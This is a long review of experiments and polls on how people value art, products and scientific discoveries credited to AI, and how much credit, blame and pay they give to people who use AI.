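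The best evidence for the explanation comes from the third and fourth experiments. In the third, 404 people answered five questions about how strongly they believed creativity is uniquely human. Only those who scored high felt less awe at the AI-labelled painting. The penalty was again larger among high scorers in the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants. This experiment was preregistered, which makes the pattern more credible. The size of the penalty is less certain because all of Millet's participants compared the two works directly. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that such comparisons can make the human work seem more creative.

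The researchers measured the belief and did not assign it, so people who hold it strongly may also differ in other ways, such as disliking AI. In the second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, the AI label reduced ratings of profundity and worth by a smaller amount among people with a more favourable view of AI in general.

It is also unclear whether anyone felt threatened. Someone who thinks that only humans can be creative has a reason to call an AI picture uncreative even without feeling threatened. Hedrih notes that the experiments did not establish why people who strongly hold this belief rate AI art lower. If they feel threatened, the penalty should grow as people learn how capable AI is, but if they are just applying their definition of creativity, it should stay about the same. Raj and colleagues gave some readers articles about AI's abilities and found no consistent change in the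 penalty, which slightly favours the second explanation. For a more direct test, researchers could give randomly chosen people a persuasive argument that machines can be creative and see whether the penalty shrinks.

### Awe, empathy and giving to charity

*AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five experiments by Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon with more than 1,500 participants. The researchers proposed that people feel less awe at art they believe is by AI, and therefore less empathy for the people it depicts. At two art museums, they showed visitors paintings of people such as miners, garment workers and disaster survivors. Visitors who thought the paintings were by AI felt less empathy than those who thought they were by a human artist, "Jamie Kendricks", and the same was true when the paintings really were by human artists. In a third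 experiment, readers felt less awe at poems they believed were by a computer program, and the researchers used a mediation analysis to attribute the readers' lower empathy to this loss of awe.

In the fourth experiment, passers-by in the lobby of a large office building looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then donate part of their participation payment to charity. Those who thought an AI had made the painting reported less awe and empathy, and were less likely to donate anything. The label affected real money here, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers had offered almost the same amount to finish a story under either label. But the money went to charity, so the donations reflect what people felt for the survivors rather than what they thought the painting was worth.

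Awe may not have caused the difference. Viewers may assume that an AI invented the people in the picture, whereas a human painter might have met the survivors or worked from photographs. Viewers would then have less reason to feel for the people shown or to give. Researchers could check this by telling every viewer that the picture shows a real disaster and naming the place. They could also vary awe without changing the label, for instance by showing the same picture at wall size or postcard size.

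In the fifth experiment, on the source of awe, people who believed that an AI had painted a scene of tsunami survivors found it less vast and felt less need to adjust their way of thinking to take it in. White suggests in Columbia Business School's *Why AI art leaves us unimpressed* that viewers of AI art stop searching for a deeper meaning. That is plausible, but Abel and Johnson's readers spent about the same time on a story under either label, so they hadn't obviously lost interest.

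Millet and colleagues also found less awe, but traced it to lower perceived creativity. The reduced awe may therefore be a later effect of the belief that creativity is human, rather than a competing explanation. The empathy results come mainly from art about suffering and other serious subjects, and Petrova points out that they may not extend to joyful or whimsical work.

### Moral objections

In early 2025 Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated art for more than $700,000, above its estimates. Over 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the AI models on copyrighted images without consent. Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, and her colleagues ran three experiments on such objections, with 100 people in each. She describes them in *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, published in Scientific American.

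In the first experiment, participants saw 40 AI images in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short text explaining that the AI learns from a large dataset of art images and descriptions, including artists' names. Those who read it found the images less morally acceptable, especially when someone would gain money or acclaim from them. Because the researchers supplied this knowledge themselves, the result is more convincing than a survey comparing experts with novices would be. But with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of moderate size or larger.

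Moral objections can explain the lower ratings in other studies only if they make the pictures less appealing as well as less acceptable. Accounts of the experiment disagree on whether they do. Bara's article in Scientific American reports that aesthetic appeal did not change, but the abstract of the research paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, and a conference summary by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, both report that the information reduced it. The paper is probably more reliable. But everyone in the first experiment judged AI images, so it can't show how much of the gap between AI and human labels comes from moral objections.

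In the second experiment, telling participants that people had exhibited, bought or praised some of the art had no clear effect on their moral judgments. In the third, participants had to link AI or human art with words such as "good" and "bad" very quickly, and showed no reliable automatic preference. Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The first experiment shows that a short text can produce an objection, but the claim about time is more speculative because it depends on not finding an automatic bias in a small sample. To support it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years.

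A cleaner test of this explanation would keep the AI label and vary how the developers got their data. If people value AI pictures less because they object to unpaid copying, the label should lower a picture's value much less when the developers paid willing artists for their work.

### Expressive and functional products

Most of these studies concern art, which people value partly for what it expresses. *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni) directly compared expressive products with functional ones. In four experiments, people chose between a human maker and a robot or algorithm. The last two columns of the table show how far the average answer leaned towards the human, where 0 is neutral. The highest possible score is 2.5 for tattoos and glasses and 3 for posters.

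| Product | Participants | Expressive use | Functional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo, by a person or a robot | 144 | Getting one: 1.5 | Removing one: 0.5 |
| Poster of a skull, designed by a person or an algorithm | 322 | Decorating a doctor's office: 1.0 | Teaching patients anatomy: 0.5 |
| Poster of a skull, drawn by a painter or a robot | 402 | Decorating a doctor's office: 1.2 | Teaching patients anatomy: 0.5 |
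| Glasses, made by people or robots | 201 | Frame: 1.0 | Lenses: 0.2 |

In every experiment, the preference for a human was at least about twice as strong for the expressive use as for the functional one. The posters are the most informative case because the picture stayed the same and only its purpose changed. But a functional purpose did not always remove the preference. People still leaned towards a doctor for removing a tattoo, even though the researchers had told them a robot would achieve identical results. They were roughly indifferent only for lenses.

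Another explanation, from Granulo and colleagues, is that people want expressive products to be unique and expect robots to make identical copies. In the glasses experiment, a wish for uniqueness statistically accounted for part of the difference between frames and lenses, while love, quality and importance did not. In the second poster experiment, the difference between decorating and teaching was clear only among people with a strong need to be unique. This explanation may not fit modern AI well, because AI can make a different picture for every customer. The researchers also did not measure the wish for precision, which could explain why people accepted robots for lenses.

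These were hypothetical choices about small purchases, mostly involving robots, but some evidence on AI fits them. In other experiments, the penalty was smaller for pictures that people saw as commercial, such as stock images. The computer games in Conlon and Schwardmann's market, which people played alone for about a minute, revealed little about the player, so this account would predict a small label effect. But Raj and colleagues' readers marked AI writing down about as much when they judged its coherence, so a product's purpose may matter more than the standard people use to judge it.

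### Vaccines, bridges and proofs

Few people choose a vaccine to express who they are, so if the penalty comes from self-expression or a wish for uniqueness, an AI-designed vaccine should lose little value, much like the lenses. The effect of effort is harder to predict. People may reward effort in art for its own sake, but in a vaccine they may take it as a sign of thorough testing. They might then value an AI-designed vaccine as much as any other but still hesitate to take it if the AI designed it in an afternoon.

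Bridges, like glasses, have functional and expressive parts. The poster and glasses results suggest that residents would accept an AI's structural calculations more readily than its design for a landmark that represents their city. Awe and empathy should matter for a memorial bridge but hardly at all for a motorway flyover.

A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, which suggests that an AI label would lower its value only slightly. But if people value AI work less because it threatens human distinctiveness, the label could lower the value of a proof as much as that of a painting, or more. The effect should then be greatest among people who believe that creativity is uniquely human and who regard mathematics as creative. Even if an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis quickly, perceived lack of effort might not lower the proof's value much, because people know that mathematicians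 had struggled with the problem since 1859.

Moral objections would depend more on where the training data came from and who profits than on the type of product. A vaccine might lose support if its developers had used patients' records without permission, even if nobody cared whether a person or an AI had designed it.

These are extrapolations from art and consumer goods, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that it is unclear how far their own results extend to books, music or scientific research. Researchers could test them by adapting the poster experiments. They could show everyone the same bridge, vary whether the label credits an engineer or an AI, and describe it as a city's new landmark to some people and as a bypass for lorries to others.

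## Trust in and funding for discoveries credited to AI

The experiments on art and consumer goods suggest that people would devalue an AI-designed vaccine less than an AI-painted picture. Research on public attitudes to AI in science has only partly tested this. Researchers have compared trust in AI advances with trust in other advances, asked people whether they would fund research that uses AI, and polled them on their hopes for cures, but they have hardly ever shown people the same discovery and varied who got the credit.

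### Trust in AI advances and in other advances

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) asked whether Americans trust news of an AI advance less than news of other scientific progress. They ran a preregistered experiment in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of the Understanding America Study, a University of Southern California internet panel designed to represent US adults. About half read three short texts about AI, and the others read three about different research. Both sets covered linguistics, medicine and personal relationships.

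After reading each text, participants rated on a 5-point scale how far they trusted the advance, given what they had just read about it. They also rated how well they understood the advance, whether it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and how excited it made them. Participants trusted the AI advance less in all three fields, but the size of the difference varied greatly.

| Field | AI text | Non-AI text | Gap in trust, in standard deviations | Reaction that accounted for most of the explained gap |
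|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | What the models behind ChatGPT can do | Babies learn language through its rhythm | 0.75 | More fear |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 | Less excitement |
| Personal relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | How brain chemicals affect romantic love | 1.22 | Less expected benefit |

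The gap in trust is small for medicine. If we randomly paired people who had read about the AI treatment with people who had read about the non-AI treatment, the person who had read about the non-AI treatment would be more trusting in about 56 of 100 pairs. For relationships, the figure would be more than 80.

The two groups read about different things, so these gaps aren't AI disclosure penalties. Trusting the finding about babies means believing it, while trusting ChatGPT may mean being willing to rely on it. The relationships texts are even harder to compare, because someone could believe everything they read about companion chatbots and still give a low score out of disapproval.

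Medicine offers the fairest comparison because both texts described a new tool against cancer. Participants read stronger evidence for the AI tool, which had missed fewer cases than conventional screening in clinical trials, while the mRNA treatment had worked only in cells and mice. They still trusted the AI tool slightly less. This may reflect wariness of AI, but a possible treatment for an aggressive cancer may also be more exciting than a better screening test, regardless of who or what developed it. Lower excitement accounted for about half of the gap in trust, so the difference in subject could explain much of it.

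The medical texts also credited people in both cases. "Researchers" had developed the algorithm, just as other researchers had developed the treatment. The experiment therefore measures trust in AI as a product of science and can't show how people would react to an AI that made the discovery itself.

Almost all of the gap in medicine came from women, whose trust was 0.35 standard deviations lower when the advance was credited to AI. Among men the difference was 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. People over 60 showed larger gaps than younger people in linguistics and relationships, but not clearly in medicine. Nikolova and Angrisani compared these groups only after running their main analysis, so the differences need to be replicated before they are used to support a theory.

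### Public money for research that uses AI

Supporting funding is more demanding than trusting a discovery, because people must decide before anyone knows what the research will find. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a preregistered survey of 1,465 people, representative of the UK population. Support for public funding was 77% for scientific research in general, but only 42% for research involving generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

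The survey also found that 34–40% of respondents would trust both the science and the scientists less if researchers had used generative AI. These shares are close to the 35-point drop in support for funding. The similarity is consistent with the same people losing trust and withdrawing their support, but it doesn't establish that. The survey's researchers do not interpret their findings as a blanket rejection of AI in science.

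Part of the drop may have little to do with AI. People often support a cause in general more readily than any particular version of it, and "scientific research" may make them think of cancer treatments, while "research using generative AI" may make them think of chatbots. Asking about research that uses another tool, such as robots or computer simulations, would show how much support falls when a question mentions any specific method. Some people outside the 42% may also have no firm view rather than be opposed.

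The drop was largest among scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger and female respondents, which suggests that teaching the public more science may not solve the problem. People who know how research works may have better reasons to worry about invented references or results that nobody can reproduce. They may also start with stronger support for science, so their support can fall further.

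### Distrust of the method and dislike of the credit

People who object to AI in research may doubt that the results are right, or they may accept the results but value them less because a machine, or the company that owns it, gets the credit. Independent confirmation should reduce the first objection but leave the second mostly unchanged.

The UK survey mostly concerns the first. It asked directly about trust in scientists who use AI, who would normally still be credited with the discovery. But people may trust these scientists less for reasons other than accuracy. Rae's readers thought less of a creator who had used AI, even though they trusted the text just as much. Taxpayers might also believe a finding and still feel that the scientists had taken a shortcut. Others may neither distrust nor dislike the research but think that AI makes it cheap enough to need less public money.

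Research on medical diagnosis suggests that reliability matters a good deal to whether people choose AI. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023) describes an experiment in which Americans chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic in an invented case. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the doctor. The researchers told some participants that studies in leading journals had proven the AI more accurate than even specialist physicians. This raised the odds of choosing AI by 48%, which would raise a 45% share to about 55%.

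Evidence of accuracy persuades some people, but many still prefer a human doctor. They may doubt the accuracy claim or want a doctor who listens, without necessarily objecting to AI getting the credit. Participants were also more likely to choose the AI clinic when they read that its staff would carefully ask about their lifestyle, values and goals. The remaining reluctance may not carry over to an AI-discovered drug, because discovering a molecule doesn't involve a relationship with a patient as diagnosis does.

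People don't distrust AI's output in every setting. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,010 people about drug companies using AI to write clinical research documents, and 66.9% agreed that AI always produces accurate and appropriate text and images. Among the Americans, the share was 46.6%. Hardly any expert would endorse the word "always", and some respondents probably agreed without much thought. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the UK figures as a general measure of whether people believe what AI produces.

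### What people think of scientists who study AI

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) examines how Americans view AI scientists, meaning people who study AI rather than AI systems that do science. It uses surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran with a national panel between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items, such as competence, shared values and whether their work benefits the country.

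AI scientists scored lowest overall, averaging 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness in February 2025, against 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in November 2023. The gap was smaller for competence, where AI scientists scored 3.65 and scientists in general 3.91, and the two groups scored almost the same on whether their field prevents fraud. AI scientists did worst on unintended consequences, scoring 2.33 against 2.85 for scientists in general, where a lower score means more concern. Many respondents evidently thought that AI scientists were good at their work but worried about its consequences.

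Attitudes to AI scientists are less partisan than attitudes to other scientists. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025. The difference was 0.85 points for scientists in general and had been 1.32 for climate scientists. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue among US adults, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

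The same data suggest why the drop in support for funding was larger among liberals in the UK. After Walter and colleagues accounted for what people thought of the scientists, more liberal people were still more supportive of federal funding for science in general and for climate science, but they were not clearly more or less supportive of funding for AI research. If British opinion follows a similar pattern, liberals' support would fall more than other people's when a question is about AI rather than science in general. This explanation is speculative because it applies findings from another country to the UK, and findings about research on AI to research that uses AI.

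Walter and colleagues found that in 2025 the best predictor of support for funding AI research was the belief that it brings benefits. They did not vary that belief, so they can't say whether evidence of benefits would increase support. People who already favour AI may be more likely to see its benefits.

The study can't show how the public would judge a discovery by an AI. A patient might distrust the engineers who built a model but trust the hospital researchers who used it to find a drug. Respondents who rated AI scientists poorly on unintended consequences may also have been thinking of chatbots, job losses or faked videos rather than of research.

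Trust in scientists in general has also been falling in the UK. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports on a survey of 5,281 adults that Ipsos ran in 2025 for the national research funder. In the survey, 70% thought scientists want to make life better for the average person, down from 82% in 2019. According to Ipsos, concern about whether scientists properly consider the risks of new technologies has also grown since then. Some people who would trust AI-assisted research less may therefore have already had doubts about researchers.

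### Hopes for cures and trust in AI companies

People respond more warmly to questions about results than to questions about methods. The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, with 48%, and helping people with disabilities came second, with 36%. The polling company YouGov ran the survey with its online panel in November and December 2025.

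Only 15% of the same respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. No other institution in the survey scored lower. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%.

At least 33% of the sample wanted cures from AI without saying they trusted the companies that make it, since 48% put cures in their top three and only 15% expressed that trust. The true share is probably higher, because it would be 33% only if everyone who trusted the companies also chose cures. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 41%.

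A patient can hope that a company finds a treatment and still want someone else to decide whether it is safe. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and 44% put safety ahead of growth.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, so independent polls are a useful check. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four young Americans did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. Around 70% of those aged 18 to 34 distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The low trust in Amodei fits other evidence.

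The enthusiasm for cures needs more qualification, because respondents who must choose three hopes from a list can pick a cure without expecting one. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults what they expected from AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 37% thought its use in areas such as diagnosis and treatment would lead to better health for patients, 36% thought it would lead to worse health, and 26% expected little difference. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI doing such tasks in their own care, while 30% were comfortable.

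Pew asked about AI at the doctor's office. People may dislike that and still welcome AI that helps to discover a drug in a laboratory. On the broader question of AI's effect on medical care, 44% of the US public and 84% of AI experts were positive, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Younger people were among the most pessimistic in the Pew survey. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while adults over 65 became more hopeful. Similarly, support for AI-assisted research in the UK fell more among younger people. In de Rooij's meta-analysis of pictures, however, younger participants penalised AI less than older ones did. Studies about art are therefore not enough to describe a whole generation as for or against AI.

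### Expecting a discovery and welcoming it

People may also disagree about whether AI can make great discoveries at all. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic ran and published, found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's own staff. The researchers asked when AI would technically be able to do a skilled expert's work, whether or not anyone used it that way. The answers are forecasts of ability and provide little evidence of how people would feel if those forecasts came true.

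The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, while 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12–21% who did so, depending on the question. Including them would put the share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery at roughly 31–34%. Staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know".

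Even so, a gap of 52 points is too large to come from the answer options alone. Anthropic's staff use advanced models every day and may know more about what is coming, but they also work for a company whose success depends on it. Both polls took place in August 2026. When Morning Consult repeated the public poll in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, so public expectations may have risen again.

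Many people who think AI can do research as well as humans still don't want it involved in their own work. In the Anthropic Public Record, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research as a workplace task, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in such work in their own jobs. Across the 14 tasks in the survey, people were more willing to accept AI where they thought it more capable, so perceived ability does seem to help.

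### Whether people would value an AI cure less

No published study seems to have compared how people value the same cure when it is credited to AI and when it is credited to human researchers. Nikolova and Angrisani used different medical advances, the UK survey covered research that had not yet produced a result, and the polls on cures did not compare AI with anyone else. The evidence suggests that people are wary of AI in research and medicine, but it can't show that they would think less of a working drug because AI discovered it.

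A hospital study offers part of a suitable design. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, researchers asked 200 patients in western China whether pharmacists or AI robots should prepare their infusion medicine. The researchers told patients that cost and performance were the same and that they would not meet whoever prepared the medicine. A patient who believed this and still chose a pharmacist would need a reason other than safety, cost or human contact.

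Researchers could apply the same approach to a discovery by describing the same new Alzheimer's drug to everyone but varying whether they credit it to scientists, to scientists who used AI, or to an AI. They could also tell some people that independent trials had confirmed the drug's benefits and others that the trials had not yet begun. If the AI label made people value the drug less only when the trials had not begun, they would be doubting the method. If it also did so when the trials had confirmed the benefits, dislike of crediting AI would be a more likely explanation.

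The answer may also depend on what "value" means. A seriously ill person might take the drug whether a human or an AI discovered it, yet think the discovery less admirable or less deserving of a prize if it was the AI's. Researchers would need to ask separately whether people would take the drug, what a health service should pay for it, and how great an achievement it was.

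## How much credit people give to someone who used AI

A manager can think a report is excellent and still think little of the employee who had AI write it. The label experiments on art and writing mostly measured what people thought of the work. Other researchers have asked how much praise, blame and money people think the person responsible for it deserves.

### Credit and blame for the same blog post

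In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it online. Robin had either written the post by hand using information from the internet, typed short prompts into a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or used a personalised model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version of the story and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

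The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost compared with writing by hand. Differences in bold are too large to put down to chance.

| Country | Credit, standard AI | Credit, personalised AI | Blame, standard AI | Blame, personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| United Kingdom | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

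People in all three countries gave Robin much less credit when Robin used a standard model. The loss was much smaller with a personalised model. None of the three remaining gaps was statistically clear on its own, but all were in the same direction, so a small loss of credit is more likely than none.

Singapore is missing from the table because of a programming error. Participants who were meant to read about a post written by hand saw an explanation of language models first, so the researchers dropped their answers. The remaining participants there gave Robin 17.6 more points of credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. The difference was about the same in the United States and slightly smaller in the United Kingdom. In China it was only 5.1 points, which could be due to chance.

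Using AI never clearly reduced the blame Robin received. It made no clear difference in the United States and China, and it increased blame in the United Kingdom. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for their experience with AI and attitudes to it. Earp and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought the personalised model had picked up errors or biases from Robin's writing.

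People give credit and blame for different things, so credit can fall while blame stays the same. Robin could earn credit for effort, skill or creativity, but using the standard model took little of any of these. Robin was blamed for skimming a harmful post and publishing it anyway, which is careless whoever wrote the text. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls this asymmetry between credit and blame an influential argument in the debate about who should be held responsible for what AI produces.

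Participants also gave Robin more blame than credit in every version of the story, even when Robin had written the post by hand. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of AI, both because it appeared without AI and because 60 points of blame may not mean the same as 60 points of credit. The evidence that AI affects credit and blame differently is that using a standard model lowered credit and did not lower blame. This is also uncertain, because each American and British group had only about 75 people and the researchers could have missed a change of a few points in blame.

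In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* (2026), Deepak, an IT developer in India, said that soon after he began openly crediting the AI coding tools he used, his managers assumed all his good work was the AI's. "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility," he said.

People don't always blame only the user, however. Earp and colleagues' participants could blame only Robin, but in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for a harm among several parties, and many blamed the AI system. When the researchers removed the AI from the list, its share often moved to the user, the victim or both. If a legal system can't hold an AI at fault, jurors may therefore blame the AI's users, and even the people it harms, more than they otherwise would.

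Credit and blame probably also depend on who takes the last step. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which people saw whoever carried out an action as more of a cause of the result. Robin's model only produced text, and Robin published it. People might put more of the blame on an AI agent that wrote and published the post by itself. Users may also assign credit and blame differently from observers. In the experiment behind *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with free use of ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and attribute errors to the AI.

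### An AI partner and a human colleague

Robin's story compares using AI with working alone. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, compared AI with a human colleague who made the same contribution. They surveyed 155 knowledge workers at their own employer, a large technology company. About half imagined writing a text for work with an AI system, and the others with a colleague. Participants then said who should get authorship credit if the partner had, for example, corrected the spelling or written half the text.

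The researchers turned the answers into scores from −3 to 3. A score of −3 means the participant is the sole author, −2 means the partner gets an acknowledgement, −1 means the partner is a secondary author, 0 means the two are equal authors, and 3 means the partner is the sole author.

| What the partner did | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
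| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned notes into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the full text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the full text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

People gave more credit for content, such as new ideas, than for form, such as grammar or structure. They usually gave an AI less credit than they gave a colleague. For example, they considered a colleague who wrote half the text an equal author, but an AI that did the same a secondary one. The differences between AI and colleague in credit for new ideas, turning notes into writing and unrequested text could be due to chance.

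Participants gave the AI clearly more credit for a full text when nobody had asked it to write one. Some explained that the person who asked for a text deserved a share of the credit because the AI would have written nothing without the request. Others pointed out that a person has to check the text, decide to publish it and answer for it. Participants also mentioned how much effort a human partner had put in, but nobody mentioned the AI's effort. One participant doubted that an AI needed credit at all, since "the point of attribution is to determine who gets paid".

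On this scale, whatever credit the partner doesn't get goes to the participant, so people who wrote with AI kept more credit than people who wrote with a colleague. This is consistent with the result for Robin, who got less credit than somebody who had no help. A writer who uses AI may get less credit than one who works alone but more than one who works with another person. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) cites an earlier study that also found people give creators more credit when they work with AI than with another human.

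However, He and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the author. People may be willing to take credit for work a machine helped them with, but give less credit to others who used one. Almost a third of the sample developed, designed or studied generative AI for a living, so their views may not be typical even of office workers.

### Lower pay for people who use AI

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants decided how much to pay workers and consistently paid less to those who had used AI. The cut appeared across different kinds of work, workers and payment, regardless of what people thought of the quality of the output. It also appeared when participants set real pay for real gig workers, so it isn't limited to survey answers.

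*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, covered 11 of these studies and 3,846 people. The researchers concluded that participants paid less to workers who used AI because they thought these workers deserved less credit. In the newer version, they trace that judgment to perceived effort and to agency, meaning how far the worker was the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Part of this explanation rests on mediation analysis, so it has the same weakness as many of the explanations for lower ratings of AI art.

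Workers who kept their agency by doing the core creative task themselves and using AI for the rest recovered most of the lost pay. AI use also had less effect on pay when an employment contract did not permit a pay cut, although in the 2025 version it still lowered pay somewhat by reducing the credit workers received. This suggests that freelancers, whose clients often set the price job by job, have more to lose from admitting that they use AI than employees on fixed salaries.

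People also think less of the character of workers who use AI. Reif (2024) describes three experiments on people who get help at work. In one, 1,203 participants judged employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. Another, with 1,746 participants, studied how managers choose between candidates who use AI and candidates who don't. Reif concludes that people think less of the abilities of those who use AI. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that observers judged AI users more harshly on competence, effort and motivation, and that this can affect hiring.

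### Whether giving less credit is fair

Giving less credit to someone who did less work isn't necessarily a bias. Robin wrote a whole post in one version of the story and typed a few prompts in another, so comparing the ratings can't show whether participants disliked the use of AI or the lack of effort. Some participants cited the lack of effort or creativity to explain their low ratings.

The result for the personalised model is good evidence that people were judging Robin's contribution. Robin did no more work on the post than with the standard model, but got most of the credit back. Participants explained that the model had learned from Robin's own writing, so Robin had in a sense done the work earlier. If they had simply disliked AI, they should have marked Robin down about as much for either model. Workers also recovered pay when they did the core task themselves, which fits this explanation.

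Clients also have an ordinary economic reason to pay less. If a client could get the same text from the same tool in ten minutes, what the writer offers has become cheaper, and the client may reasonably refuse the old price even if they value the result as much as before.

But effort can't easily explain the whole AI penalty. In one of Kim and colleagues' studies, help from another person raised a worker's pay, even though that help also saves the worker effort. Perhaps people thought the worker would share the money with the helper, or saw finding good help as a skill.

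People also mark down AI users when they are paid to judge accurately. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who had finished one job saw profiles of 20 other workers, showing how accurate each had been and how much each had relied on AI. They then scored each worker, and earned more if their scores matched the number of correct answers that worker gave in a second job. They gave lower scores to workers who had relied more on AI, even though they had been judged for their own use of AI.

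This may have been a sensible bet, since a person who relied more on AI to reach the same accuracy has shown less skill of their own. It was a mistake only if the heavier users did just as well as the lighter users in the second job. The experiment does show that people apply the penalty even when something is at stake, so it isn't merely the result of careless answers.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that some people will give up their own resources to punish those who use language models. This is harder to defend than a client cutting a fee, because the punisher doesn't save any money. The researchers explain the punishment partly by a sense of fairness, in which people should earn what they get through effort. On that view, the punishers are applying the same rule as Robin's critics, but at their own expense.

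At work, the main problem may be that people have to guess how much the AI did. Christoph Riedl, one of Kim's co-authors, told The Next Web that when workers disclose AI use without details, managers seem to assume the workers used it in a way that reduces their own agency. One employee, Aubrey, spent more than a year on a project to speed up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager then told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI, and her next annual review was lukewarm. If that account is right, the manager gave her less credit even though she had put in the effort.

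More detailed disclosure should help in such cases. Jessica He, who led the survey of knowledge workers, helped design a toolkit for recording what a chatbot generated and what a human checked. But disclosure can put people off using AI. An engineering executive at Adidas said that when attribution was mandatory, his engineers stopped using AI because they did not want their best work footnoted as co-written by Claude. Crediting the outcome instead of the tool worked better, he said.

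### Where the missing credit goes

Others may gain the 25 points of credit that Robin loses. Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, but in written comments some participants gave the credit to the model, which one American said "did all of the work". Other participants were thinking of the training data. One Singaporean gave Robin credit for using the personalised model because its output was "not statistically derived from the masses". This suggests that some of the credit for a standard model's output belongs to the many people whose writing it learned from.

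Lima and colleagues held an online art contest in which 264 people made images with the image generator DALL-E 3, and the ten best entries won $25 each. Another 168 people only judged the entries. Everyone rated how strongly they agreed that each of four parties was an author of an image: the user, the AI model, the company that developed it, and the artists whose work it was trained on.

On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 is neutral, the artists scored 0.58 and the user 0.51. The AI model scored 0.03, so on average people neither agreed nor disagreed that it was an author. The company that developed the model scored lowest, at −0.48. Participants rated each party separately, so they could credit one without taking credit from another. The credit that the user doesn't get seems to go in small amounts to several parties.

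The order changed when people were asked about rights. More than 60% thought the user should be allowed to display or copy the image commercially, and about 50% thought the artists should be. A third would give these rights to the company, but only 19% would give them to the AI model. People may see little point in giving commercial rights to a program that can't spend the money, while a company can have a claim to profits without being an author. Only about 9% thought that anyone should be free to use the images commercially.

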